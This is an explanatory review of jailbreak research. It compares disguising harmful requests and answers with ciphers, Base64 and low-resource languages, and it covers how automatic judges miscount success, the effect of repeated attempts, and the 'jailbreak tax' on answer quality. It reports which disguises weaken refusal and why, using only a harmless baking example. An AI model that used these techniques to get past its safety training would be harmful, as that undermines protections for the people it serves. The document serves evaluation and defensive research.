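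The doubling may partly be a selection effect. Adding the output cipher makes the task harder and changes which questions the models decipher. If the questions they still decipher are mostly short and simple, or are deciphered mostly by the more capable models, s could rise without any change in how readily a model refuses. The overall rates don't have this problem, but they don't separate refusal from comprehension.

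If the result is correct, it matters more for capable models. An output cipher would barely reduce comprehension in a model that deciphers nearly everything, so it would raise the attack's overall success rate too. That would agree with the Base64 experiment, in which GPT-4 could handle Base64 in both the request and the answer, and encoding the answer as well as the request added eight successes. This is an extrapolation, though, and it assumes that the stronger model's safety training has not improved along with its ability to decipher.

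*WordGame* offers a looser comparison. Adding a response-side element to a disguised request raised the attack's success rate from 68% to 80% on GPT-4 and from 38% to 76% on Claude 3. The two increases come from different elements, and the one that reached 76% on Claude 3 reached only 78% on GPT-4. More importantly, these elements only put harmless material before a readable answer, so the results cannot show what encoding the answer does. The ablation (a test that adds or removes one component at a time) also did not try a response-side element with a plain request, so it cannot show which side matters more. The results still support the idea that changing how an answer begins weakens refusal.

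*Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (Rivasseau, 2026) reports that results varied among recent models and that reasoning in plain English before answering tended to restore refusal. Restating the Base64 request in English may have had the same effect on GPT-4, on a small scale. The chat models of 2023 had no separate reasoning stage, so telling a model to encode its answer could remove plain language from the whole reply. A model that reasons first can still consider the question and its answer in English before encoding anything, so the gap between one-sided and two-sided disguises could be much smaller.

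### Judging an answer in code

All these rates depend on a judge, the person or program that decides whether an attack worked. Wei and colleagues did the judging themselves, but most later studies use automatic judges, and encoded answers can make those overcount or undercount successful attacks.

Suppose the user asks the baking model to reply in a Caesar cipher. The table compares a judge that checks for refusal phrases, one that checks for readable baking instructions, and one that deciphers the reply before assessing it.

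| Reply | What it contains | Judge looking for refusal phrases | Judge looking for readable harm | Judge that deciphers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Pla iorxu dqg zdwhu" | a recipe | success | failure (wrong) | success |
| "L'p vruub" | an apology | success (wrong) | failure | failure |
| "Qtv bkke xwo" | nothing | success (wrong) | failure | failure |
| "I'm sorry" | an apology | failure | failure | failure |

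The refusal-phrase judge marks every attack as a success unless the response contains an apology in plain English. The judge that can't decipher the responses marks every attack as a failure, and it looks accurate on most rows only because that verdict never changes.

A model can refuse in encoded text. In one published transcript, Claude v1.3 was asked an unencoded question and told to answer in Base64, and its reply decodes to a one-sentence moral objection. Wei and colleagues labelled the reply "unclear". A search for common English refusal phrases would have found none and counted the attack as successful.

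The size of the distortion follows from a short formula. Let q be the true share of attacks that succeed, s the share of those successes that the judge detects, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. The reported rate is

R = s × q + f × (1 − q)

If 30 of 100 coded replies contain recipes, 50 contain gibberish or a coded apology, and 20 contain a plain apology, the true success rate is 30%. The refusal-phrase judge would give 80%. A judge that detects one coded recipe in ten and has no false positives would give 3%. In a study comparing disguised requests with disguised answers, the second judge would make disguising the answer look harmless, while the refusal-phrase judge would greatly exaggerate its success, particularly on a model that writes the code badly.

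*JBShield* (2025), which studies a two-sided Base64 attack among others, gives direct evidence that encodings are hard for automatic judges. For each jailbreak, it compares hand labels for 50 responses with those from an automatic refusal judge built on Mistral-7B, a small open model. The judge did well on every kind of attack except the encoding-based ones, and the paper does not rely on it for those.

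A stronger judge helps but still makes many mistakes. In *H4RM3L*, Doumbouya, Nandi and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 sort responses into the three categories that Wei and colleagues used, and compared its labels with the consensus of human annotators on 122 responses. GPT-4 agreed with the consensus 78% of the time, while individual annotators agreed with it 93% of the time. Of the responses that GPT-4 labelled harmful, 72% were harmful according to the consensus, and GPT-4 found 76% of the harmful ones.

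These two errors nearly cancel in the average success rate. If humans would find 100 harmful responses, GPT-4 finds 76 of them and adds about 30 false ones, for a reported total of about 106. But the errors may not cancel for each disguise. If most of the missed responses are coded and most of the false ones are in plain language, the total will be nearly right but the comparison between input-side and output-side disguises will be wrong. To trust that comparison, we would need GPT-4's error rates for plain and coded responses separately.

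### Judges can reverse a ranking

Scoring problems affect more than coded answers, and they are large enough to change how attacks rank. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* compared automatic judges with human ratings on 1,361 responses to many kinds of jailbreaks. On a scale from 0 to 1, searching for refusal phrases overstated the success of attacks by 0.48 on average, while OpenAI's moderation tool understated it by 0.16. On GPT-3.5 Turbo, the phrase search's ranking of jailbreak methods had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, so the methods it rated highly tended to be those that people rated poorly.

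Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show the effect on an input-side disguise in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*. They tried eight attacks on three open models, using 50 requests from AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful prompts. One attack translated each request into four low-resource languages and kept the best result. The phrase search counted this attack as a success in 144 of 150 cases, the highest rate of any attack. A judge based on Qwen3-30B, which scored how specific and convincing the answers were, counted 4 successes, the lowest rate.

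Nguyen and colleagues then read the final responses from one of the models, Vicuna-7B, and found that 31 of the 50 were only the request translated back into English. In the baking example, the user asks in Zulu how to bake bread and the model replies "How do I bake bread?" The reply contains no apology, so the phrase search counts it as a jailbreak. These echoed questions show that 96% is far too high, but the Qwen3 judge's 2.7% isn't necessarily the true rate either, because the judge has not been checked against human labels in this setting.

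Something as small as a punctuation mark can also cause a judge to err. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) sent 250 prompts to each of seven open models. Their rule-based judge counted a response as a success unless it contained a listed refusal phrase or was shorter than 50 characters. By this measure, attacks succeeded 16.8% of the time on Llama-3-8B and 40.8% on Llama-3.1-8B, which made the newer model look much less safe. A second judge, the model Phi-4, assessed the content of the responses and put the rates at 17.2% and 18.4%.

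Much of the original gap arose because the list of refusal phrases used straight apostrophes and so missed refusals that wrote "I can't" with a curly one. At least 49 of Llama-3.1-8B's 102 supposed successes were refusals of this kind, and removing them alone lowers its rate to about 21%. The length rule also wrongly counted many confused attempts at decoding as successes. For example, if the baking model misread a question in cipher and wrote a paragraph about growing tomatoes, the rule would count that as a success.

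Input-side disguises clearly changed how the models responded, but even with the better judge, Phi-4, the size of the effect depends on whether partly harmful answers count. Each model received 50 disguised requests, including some in Base64, ROT13 and other languages. Phi-4 rated 62.3% of the responses to them as at least partly harmful, compared with 7.7% for direct requests. It rated only 7.1% of the responses to disguised requests as fully harmful, meaning that they gave usable harmful content. A partly harmful answer might carry heavy warnings or lack important details.

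Even that conclusion is provisional. Niloy and Rahaman have not validated Phi-4's labels against expert human ones, and a preliminary check by a non-expert found much lower rates of harm. Phi-4 was also given only the first 500 characters of each response. The study did not test an output-side version, so it has no figure to compare with the 62.3%.

### The number of attempts

Success rates also depend on how many chances the attacker gets. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

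P = 1 − (1 − p)^K

As Nguyen and colleagues point out, an attack that works 1% of the time reaches about 60% over 90 attempts. Comparing attacks that had different numbers of attempts could therefore easily mislead. In the Base64 experiment, the encoded request alone succeeded on 9% of prompts on GPT-4. With five independent attempts at that rate, it would reach about 38%, slightly above the 34% that the two-sided attack managed with one. The true increase would probably be smaller, because attempts at the same prompt are not independent and some prompts are much harder than others.

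Plain requests also succeed more often when they are repeated. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 undisguised harmful requests to Llama 2 a hundred times each, with some randomness in the answers. Every request succeeded at least once according to the phrase search, and half did according to the Qwen3 judge. An informal reading by hand put the figure at about 42%. A disguise that scores 40% after many attempts may therefore have added little, and researchers can only tell if they give the plain requests the same number of attempts.

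This limits what we can learn by comparing figures from different papers. Wei and colleagues allowed one attempt per prompt and read each answer themselves. *WordGame* allowed several attempts per request and used GPT-4 as its judge. The 34% for two-sided Base64 and the 80% for a disguised request with harmless material before the answer come from different prompts, judges and numbers of attempts, so the difference between them is almost no evidence of which disguise is stronger.

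## Do rare languages work like ciphers on each side?

Rare languages mostly work like ciphers when used in requests. Models often answer harmful requests in Zulu and, as with ciphers, this seems to happen because they understand the language better than their safety training covers it. When the answer is in a rare language, the effect is smaller and less regular in the few available tests.

Unlike a cipher, a language has no key, so anyone who knows Zulu or has a translation program can read "bhaka isinkwa", and so can a filter trained on Zulu. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) mentions filters reported to cover 17 and 119 languages. The user also doesn't have to explain the language to the model, so the prompt lacks the wording about encoded text that made Llama-3.1-8B refuse so many harmless requests.

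Models tend to answer in the language of the question, and this difference from ciphers most complicates a comparison of the two sides. If a user asks the baking model about bread in Zulu, the recipe will probably be in Zulu too, which disguises both the input and the output, even though the user gave no instruction about the answer. To disguise only the input, the user has to ask for a reply in English.

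The strength of this tendency varies by model. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, measured it in models that had just fetched an English web page for the user. Four closed-weight models, whose parameters are private, answered in English only 6% of the time when the request was in Chinese or Hindi, and 22% of the time when it was in Igbo or Swahili. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters did so 55% of the time for Chinese or Hindi and 71% for Igbo or Swahili. The same translated request can therefore disguise both the input and the output on one model but only the input on another.

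### The first experiments

In English, GPT-4 refused 99% of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023), in *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, used Google Translate to put the same requests into 12 other languages and sent them to the June 2023 version of the model with no other jailbreak technique. They did not specify which language GPT-4 should answer in. Their published examples include answers in Zulu and Scots Gaelic, a refusal in English, and a reply in Spanish to a request in Guarani. They translated the answers back into English, and people labelled them.

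An answer counted as harmful only if it stayed on topic and either encouraged the harmful aim or offered at least one step towards it. Answers were labelled "unclear" if they were nonsense, misread the request or only translated it. The table shows seven of the 13 languages, counting English.

| Language of the request | Harmful | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |
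| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Hindi | 6.5% | 91.9% | 1.5% |
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of requests for which at least one of the first four languages worked. If the four languages had succeeded independently of one another, that share would have been about 84%. The two figures are close, so much of the 79% comes from having four attempts instead of one.

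Yong and colleagues also tried two-sided Base64 on the same 520 requests, and it succeeded once. Each of the four rare languages did far better in this comparison, which is the most direct one between a language and an encoding. This doesn't show that languages are the stronger disguise in general, because two-sided Base64 had worked on about a third of the prompts in the experiment by Wei and colleagues. Yong and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have added protection against such known attacks.

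One of their transcripts also shows a difference on the answer side. GPT-4 responded to a harmful request in Scots Gaelic with an answer that began, also in Scots Gaelic, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with this". A model can learn such apologies from ordinary text in a rare language, but very little text begins with "L'p vruub", which is "I'm sorry" with each letter shifted three places. Answering in a rare language should therefore suppress the apology less than answering in cipher, although one transcript is only an illustration.

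Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) published similar findings at almost the same time in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*. Native speakers translated 315 harmful prompts into nine languages, and the researchers sent them to ChatGPT and to the same version of GPT-4. They also let the model choose the answer language and translated the answers into English with Google Translate. GPT-4 then labelled the answers, after a pilot study in which its labels agreed closely with human ones.

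In English, ChatGPT and GPT-4 each gave unsafe answers less than 1% of the time. For three high-resource languages, the average was 4.3% on ChatGPT and 3.6% on GPT-4, and for three low-resource languages it was 14.9% and 10.2%. An attacker who could choose among the three low-resource languages for each prompt would have succeeded on 23% of prompts on GPT-4.

That is far below 79%, but the two studies mostly agree where they overlap. On GPT-4, the rate for Chinese was 2.7% in Yong and colleagues' study and 3.5% in Deng and colleagues'. The rates were 0.6% and 2.5% for Italian, and 13.3% and 12.7% for Bengali. The choice of languages probably explains most of the difference in the combined figures. Deng and colleagues class Bengali as low-resource, while Yong and colleagues class it as mid-resource and count only languages such as Hmong as low-resource. The term has no fixed boundary, so a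 success rate for low-resource languages means little without a list of the languages tested.

Translation quality hardly mattered for Deng and colleagues' single questions, which drew unsafe answers 11.2% of the time with machine translation and 10.2% with human translation. It seems to matter more in longer conversations. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports harmful responses 76% of the time when native speakers carried out the attack and 60% with automatic translation.

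Translation can even weaken an attack that depends on persuasion. When Deng and colleagues combined the translated questions with a well-known role-play prompt in English, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 81% of the time. Translating the role-play as well lowered the rate to 59%, with the largest drop in the low-resource languages. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) found a related effect in two small open models, which refused adversarial prompts much more often in Bengali than in English.

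### Harmful answers and missed requests

An attack in a rare language can fail because the model refuses or because it doesn't follow the request. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *The Language Barrier*, measured the two separately. They translated harmful prompts into 19 languages with an open translation model, sent them to GPT-4 and translated the answers back into English. GPT-4 then sorted the answers into harmful, harmless (meaning that the model recognized the intent and refused) and irrelevant. From these counts they calculated two rates:

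harmful rate H = harmful / (harmful + harmless)

following rate F = (harmful + harmless) / all answers

As with ciphers, multiplying the two rates gives the overall success rate, H × F.

In nine high-resource languages, GPT-4's harmful rate was between 0% and 2%, and its following rate was at least 98%. In the low-resource languages, the harmful rate averaged about 30% and the following rate about 74%. GPT-4 was worse at refusing requests in these languages, which raises the jailbreak success rate, but it was also worse at understanding them, which lowers it.

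Separating comprehension from refusal changes which languages look poorly protected. When GPT-4 understood a request, it gave a harmful answer 28% of the time in Kamba and 26% in Armenian. But it understood only 65% of the Kamba requests, compared with 82% of the Armenian ones, so the overall success rate was lower for Kamba (18%) than for Armenian (21%). Leaving unclear answers out of Yong and colleagues' figures similarly moves Hmong from third place to first. Only 29% of the Hmong requests got harmful answers, but 86% of the answers that were clearly harmful or clearly harmless were harmful, compared with 76% for Zulu and 49% for Scots Gaelic.

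If a better model understood every request and its harmful rate stayed at 30%, the success rate in Shen and colleagues' low-resource languages would rise from about 22% to 30%. The harmful rate might change, though, because the requests that GPT-4 missed may differ from those it followed. Errors by the translation program, which Shen and colleagues acknowledge as a source of noise, may also have caused some of the irrelevant answers.

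Their training experiments suggest that the gap in refusal arises during safety training. Before it, Llama 2 had a harmful rate of 77% in high-resource languages and 80% in low-resource ones. In Meta's safety-trained version, the rate fell to roughly a third in high-resource languages but only to 57% in low-resource ones, as mismatched generalization predicts.

One remedy is to translate the safety training too. Shen and colleagues tried this with reinforcement learning on Llama 2, but the rate of harmful answers in low-resource languages fell only from 80% to 78%. The reward model, which scores answers during training, was no better than chance at distinguishing good answers from bad ones in those languages. Deng and colleagues fine-tuned ChatGPT, a stronger model, on 500 examples in ten languages and cut its average unsafe rate outside English from 10.2% to 4.0%. Safety training in a rare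 language may work only once the model knows the language fairly well.

### The Scots Gaelic dispute

In *How to evaluate jailbreak methods*, Bowen, Emmons and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce the 43% success rate for Scots Gaelic. They sent GPT-4 the request from a published example in which it had seemed to begin explaining how to make a bomb. The new answer began much the same way, but the full text contained nothing useful. They concluded that the attack was "at best only partially successful".

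For a question about baking bread, such an answer might be: "Decide what kind of bread you want. Gather suitable ingredients, combine them carefully and test the result." This is on topic and isn't a refusal, but it's too vague to follow as a recipe.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, by the same team, gives three full answers to this one request and calls the reproduced outputs generally vacuous or incoherent. These answers are good evidence that the published example was misleading, since it ended before the lack of content became visible. They are weaker evidence about the 43% figure, which is based on 520 requests. Some of the incoherence could also come from Google Translate, which both teams used to translate the answers back into English.

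The team's wider tests do suggest that translation attacks produce poor answers. Bowen and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing they were. Apart from two families of attack that use one model to persuade another, no jailbreak averaged more than 0.37. The team names translation among the "empty" jailbreaks.

Yong and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply, but they anticipated part of the criticism in their original paper. They noted that harmful answers obtained through translation were less detailed than those from an English role-play attack. They also counted an answer as a success if it contained at least one applicable step. The 43% figure may therefore be roughly right as a measure of how often GPT-4 failed to refuse, but greatly overstate how often it gave real help.

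The echoed questions that Nguyen and colleagues found on Vicuna-7B can't explain the 43% either. Nguyen and colleagues used the same four languages as Yong and colleagues, but tested much weaker models, and Yong and colleagues had classified an answer as unclear if it only translated the request.

### Changing one language at a time

Unlike these studies, an October 2026 experiment by Nawal and colleagues controlled the language of the answer. Models could fetch web pages, and each of 296 harmful requests came with a link to a page that directly helps with it. The model decided whether to fetch the page, then wrote an answer, which GPT-4o scored for harm. In the baking example, the user would ask how to bake bread and supply a link to a recipe.

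In the output-side test, the request stayed in English and the page was in Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili. The researchers told the model to answer either in English or in the language of the page, and compared only the requests for which it fetched the page both times. Across the four closed-weight models, 50.3% of answers were harmful when the model had to answer in English and 57.4% when it had to use the other language. Scoring English translations of the foreign-language answers gave almost the same increase, so errors by the judge in those languages probably don't explain it.

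About half of the answers that became harmful had been refusals in English, which fits the idea that an unusual opening displaces the apology. But the share of harmful answers rose by 12.3 percentage points in Chinese and Hindi and by only 1.4 in Igbo and Swahili, which is within the margin of error. If rarity caused the effect, Igbo and Swahili should have had the largest increase. Their small average combines opposite results, since GPT-4.1 became much safer when it answered in Swahili, while the other three models became more harmful overall. On the small open models, requiring answers in Igbo or Swahili reduced harm by 13.3 points.

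Translating the request had a larger effect. Among requests that the closed-weight models pursued in both languages, the harmful share was 19 to 39 points higher in each of six other languages than in English. Most of the answers were also not in English, so this is close to a two-sided test. Together, the two results suggest that translating the request has more effect than translating the answer, whereas the Base64 experiment found no difference between the two sides. The comparison is rough because the web page was in English in one test and translated in the other.

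Nawal and colleagues also checked whether the models were simply more willing to fetch any page. In both English and Igbo, the closed-weight models fetched the page for about 95% of harmless requests. For harmful requests, the share rose from 39% in English to 73% in Igbo, so the models lost much of their ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

No published study appears to have tested every combination of request language and answer language. The main experiments of Nawal and colleagues don't include the pure input-side case, a translated request with a required English answer, so it is unclear how much of the 19 to 39 points comes from the request alone. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that an English request with a foreign-language answer was a stronger attack than a fully translated exchange, but only in models deliberately fine-tuned to comply.

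### Refusal in more recent models

The same experiment gives some of the most recent figures by language. The table shows the approximate share of harmful requests that passed both stages for each closed-weight model, calculated by multiplying how often the model fetched the page by how often its answer was then harmful.

| Model | English | Chinese | Hindi | Swahili | Igbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
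| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9% | 18% | 16% | 29% | 62% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11% | 21% | 21% | 37% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 36% | 33% | 34% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 22% | 45% | 43% | 46% | 62% |

Every model did worse outside English, but by very different amounts. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the safest of the four in English but no safer than GPT-4.1 in Igbo, while Gemini 2.5 Flash changed little. Every request came with a page that helped to answer it, so these are not refusal rates for ordinary chat. All four models date from 2025. Their developers have since released stronger ones and may have published newer figures by language in their safety reports.

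Low rates of harm also need checking, because a model may have failed to answer rather than refused. Nawal and colleagues used an automatic judge to sort the harmless responses from models required to write in Igbo or Swahili. For the small open models, only 18% of these responses were real refusals, and 79% were failed answers or complaints about the language. For the closed-weight models, more than 80% were real refusals. *Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (2025) likewise attributes low success rates in Swahili to the models' inability to write coherent Swahili.

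Switching languages does not always help the attacker, even when the model can use the new language. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, in multi-turn conversations. Languages other than English did not consistently make the attacks more successful, and GPT-5.1 showed no clear differences between languages. The conversation records suggest that the agents often used their tools imperfectly in other languages, so an agent could agree to a harmful task and then fail to complete it.

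## How much does each disguise damage the answer?

If the baking model answers a disguised question with a recipe that calls for 50 grams of flour instead of 500, the attack has gotten past refusal training but the bread will fail. Disguising the request and disguising the answer can both cause errors like this. There are good reasons to expect more of them from disguising the answer, but researchers have mostly measured the damage done by whole attacks rather than by each disguise separately.

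### Reading a code and writing one

A model that misreads one letter of "Krz gr L ednh euhdg?" and gets "How do I bake breud?" can still tell what the user wants, because ordinary English contains more letters than a reader needs. Models can apparently do some of this decoding without writing out the plain text. *ICL CIPHERS* (2025) reworded tasks with substitution ciphers and found that six models did slightly but consistently better when the substitution was reversible. Its analysis of the models' internals also showed signs of decoding.

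Context can't repair every part of an answer. A user can guess what "flur" means, but if 500 grams becomes 300, nothing looks wrong. In an encoding that changes digits as well as letters, such as Base64, the model has to get every character of a quantity right. If it writes each character correctly with probability p, and errors are independent, the chance that n characters are all correct is

P = pⁿ

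At 99% accuracy per character, a recipe with 80 characters of quantities has a 0.99^80, or about 45%, chance of having them all correct. At 99.9% accuracy, the chance rises to about 92%. Real errors probably cluster, which would leave more recipes intact for the same error rate.

The difference between reading and writing disguised text therefore depends on how much of the text can be repaired from context. A garbled number is as hard to recover in "How much yeast do I need for 850 grams of flour?" as it is in a recipe. But most questions are short and consist mainly of words, while a useful recipe is longer and full of quantities. The user can also encode the request without errors by using software, whereas the model usually has to encode the answer itself.

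There is a second reason to expect writing to be harder. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) argues that language models favour probable text even in tasks with only one correct answer. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

If a model hasn't learned a cipher well, the last factor makes it more likely to produce text that is common in general. This helps with decoding, where the correct output is normal English, but not with encoding, where the correct output is something like "Pla iorxu dqg zdwhu".

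Tests on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 fit this account. Both models decoded ROT13 more accurately when the hidden sentence was likely. When they encoded sentences into ROT13, the probability of the original sentence had only a small effect on GPT-4's accuracy and no significant effect on GPT-3.5's. These tests compared likely sentences with unlikely ones, so a general difference between reading and writing is an inference.

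The same pull towards probable text can make reading errors hard to notice. When GPT-4 decoded a cipher with a shift of two, it turned "Well, if they don't come" into "Well, if there isn't cake". When writing a sentence about governance in ROT13, it instead dropped letters, and the result decodes to "govance has been frustring dayly". A person can easily fill in those missing letters but couldn't recover a missing digit.

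*Base64Bench*, a benchmark from October 2025, tested Base64 encoding and decoding separately on 1,700 texts, without tools or written reasoning. Most models decoded better than they encoded, though Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2 were among the exceptions. On strings of about 130 random characters, Claude 3.7 Sonnet perfectly decoded 58% and encoded 42%. If errors were independent, those rates would correspond to about 99.6% and 99.3% accuracy per character. Context doesn't help with random characters, so this model's advantage in decoding them came from something other than using context to repair errors.

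Ordinary text was much easier, and all but the smallest models encoded common words and technical phrases well. Many failures were also near misses. Across both tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 75.9% of the texts exactly right and 91.6% at least 95% right. An accuracy of 95% would be enough for the method section of a recipe but might not be for the ingredient list.

### The cost of length

Disguised text also takes more tokens. Tokenizers, which split text into tokens, often use one token for a common English word but many for an unfamiliar string. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025), a companion paper by Maskey and colleagues, measured the increase with a tokenizer used by GPT-4. A Caesar cipher multiplied the number of tokens by 2.48, Morse code by 6.90 and Bacon's cipher by 7.93. At those rates, a 300-token bread recipe would take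 about 740 tokens in the Caesar cipher and 2,400 in Bacon's.

Disguises that add length do more damage in both the prompt and the answer, but the effect should be larger in the answer. The model writes one token at a time and builds on what it has already written, so every extra token is another chance to make a mistake and carry it forward.

The length of an encoded text only partly explains how well a model deciphers it. A text in Morse is almost as long as the same text in Bacon's cipher, yet with one worked example GPT-4o deciphered 86% of the Morse texts exactly and none of the Bacon ones. The companion paper attributes the difference to training data, in which Morse is common and Bacon's cipher is rare.

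The evidence on request length is stronger. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Anthropic's models. The more tokens a jailbreak added to the request, the more accuracy the models tended to lose, with a rank correlation of 0.69. The relationship also held among the 19 cipher-based jailbreaks alone (0.59). After accounting for length, the researchers found no clear effect from how low a probability a model assigned to the disguised text.

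### Scoring an answer for usefulness

Counting non-refusals misses all of this damage. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, whose team found the Scots Gaelic bomb instructions useless, proposes a score that also takes quality into account:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A language model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is from 1 to 5, and the formula rescales each rating to run from 0 to 1. A bread recipe rated 4 for being specific and 5 for being convincing would score (0.75 + 1) / 2, or about 0.88. An answer with no specific help, such as "gather suitable ingredients and combine them", counts as a refusal and scores zero.

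On the same 1,361 responses that exposed the phrase search's errors, the automatic score differed from the median of five human ratings by only 0.077 on average, with almost no overall bias. Its ranking of jailbreak methods on GPT-3.5 Turbo correlated at 0.85 with the human ranking.

However, a convincing answer can still be wrong. A recipe with 300 grams of flour instead of 500 is just as specific as the correct one, and an automatic judge could easily miss the difference. The human raters' instructions covered this better because they included checking facts and decoding Base64 answers. The score identifies empty answers well but may miss the small errors a model is likely to make when it encodes its answer.

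A model that can refuse may score low because it is unwilling to answer or because it is unable to. The same paper describes two experiments that remove unwillingness as a cause. In the first, the researchers applied 37 jailbreaks to 313 harmful prompts and sent them to Dolphin, an open model trained not to refuse. In the second, they applied the jailbreaks to 171 harmless questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and sent them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that best avoided refusal on ordinary models tended to produce the worst answers.

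That trend is probably somewhat exaggerated. The researchers measured refusal on the ordinary models with a phrase search, which counts gibberish as a non-refusal, and a disguise that produces gibberish will also ruin the model's exam result. Some of the apparent trade-off between avoiding refusal and giving good answers may therefore come from the phrase search. The loss of ability doesn't depend on that search, because the researchers scored Dolphin's answers and GPT-4o's exam results without it.

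The 37 jailbreaks included the same four versions of Base64 that Wei and colleagues had compared. Running all four on harmless exam questions is almost exactly the experiment needed to compare disguising the request with disguising the answer. But the paper discusses the trend across all the jailbreaks and draws no conclusion about either kind of disguise.

### The jailbreak tax

Judging whether a harmful answer is correct takes expertise, and the researcher also needs to know how well the model would have answered without the jailbreak. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by making models refuse harmless mathematics and biology questions with known answers.

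Three methods were used to make models refuse school mathematics problems. The simplest was an instruction to refuse the topic, placed where the attacker could not change it, which made Llama 3.1 70B refuse 99.6% of the problems. Fine-tuning the same model on examples of refusals produced a refusal rate of 95.5%. The third method relied on Claude 3.5 Haiku's own safety training. The problems were rewritten to sound dangerous, so that a sum about apples became a sum about bombs, and Claude refused 92.8% of them. A parallel set about unicorns and magic potions provided a baseline for how well Claude handled strange wording without the danger.

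The jailbreak tax is the fraction of normal accuracy that a model loses when it answers under a jailbreak:

JTax = (BaseUtil − JailUtil) / BaseUtil

BaseUtil is the original model's accuracy. JailUtil is the jailbroken model's accuracy on only the questions it answers, so a refusal doesn't count as a wrong answer. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of the school problems. If only 47% of its answers were right under a jailbreak, the tax would be (93.9 − 47) / 93.9, or about 50%.

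Refusal training did not itself cause the loss of accuracy. When Nikolić and colleagues simply overrode the instruction to refuse, the model's accuracy returned to normal. The largest losses, up to 92%, came from an attack in which a second model rewrote the request in readable language rather than in code.

For their translation attack, Nikolić and colleagues translated the questions into Chinese, Serbian and Swahili, as examples of languages with large, moderate and small amounts of training data. On the hardest level of a set of competition problems, Llama 3.1 70B lost more than 40% of its accuracy. It solved 44.5% of those problems in the original English, so it solved fewer than about 27% after translation. This figure is for translation as a whole and does not show whether Swahili reduced accuracy more than Chinese. Some of the loss may also come from translations that dropped or changed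 a condition of the problem.

These tests can measure damage to a model's reading and reasoning, but little of the damage to its writing. Nikolić and colleagues score only a final number or a multiple-choice letter, so a model that explained its solution in clumsy Swahili would lose no points if the final number was right. A bread recipe, by contrast, has to be clear and correct throughout.

### Losses with both sides disguised

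In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues reported results for Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult multiple-choice science questions. Allowed to reason before answering, the model scored 74.2% without a disguise, and 32.3% and 49% under two attacks that split the request into fragments and disguised the answer. The jailbreak tax was about 56% and 34%, respectively.

These figures may understate the damage. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. If the model guesses whenever an attack prevents it from working out the answer, the scores should be compared by how far they exceed 25%. Claude scored 49.2 points above chance on the undisguised questions, 7.3 points above under the first attack, and 24 points above under the second. It therefore kept about 15% of its advantage over guessing under the first attack and 49% under the second.

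Neither result shows how much of the loss came from each side. Suppose reading the fragments leaves a fraction a of the model's accuracy, and disguising the answer leaves a fraction b of what remains. For the first attack,

a × b = 32.3 / 74.2 ≈ 0.44

That would fit a = 0.9 and b = 0.48, in which case almost all the damage came from disguising the answer, but it would fit a = 0.48 and b = 0.9 equally well. Telling the two cases apart would have required running each half of the attack alone.

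No published study appears to have measured the jailbreak tax separately for input and output. *Base64Bench* tests reading and writing separately but contains no problems to solve, and the tests with harder questions either disguise both input and output or don't report separate results for each.

### Newer models lose less

Zhu and colleagues give the most recent evidence on how the jailbreak tax changes with model ability. They tested 28 jailbreaks, most of them from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, on harmless questions from five science benchmarks. Averaged over all jailbreaks and benchmarks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. The table shows the results on GPQA Diamond, with each loss calculated from the two accuracies in its row.

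| Model | Accuracy without a jailbreak | Average accuracy under 28 jailbreaks | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 39.1% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.2% | 51.4% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% | 56.6% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.3% | 68.5% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.9% | 70.9% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 92.4% | 87.3% | 6% |

The strongest model did better under attack than Opus 4.5 did when it wasn't attacked. Zhu and colleagues expect future models to keep even more of their ability under attack, and they advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model less capable.

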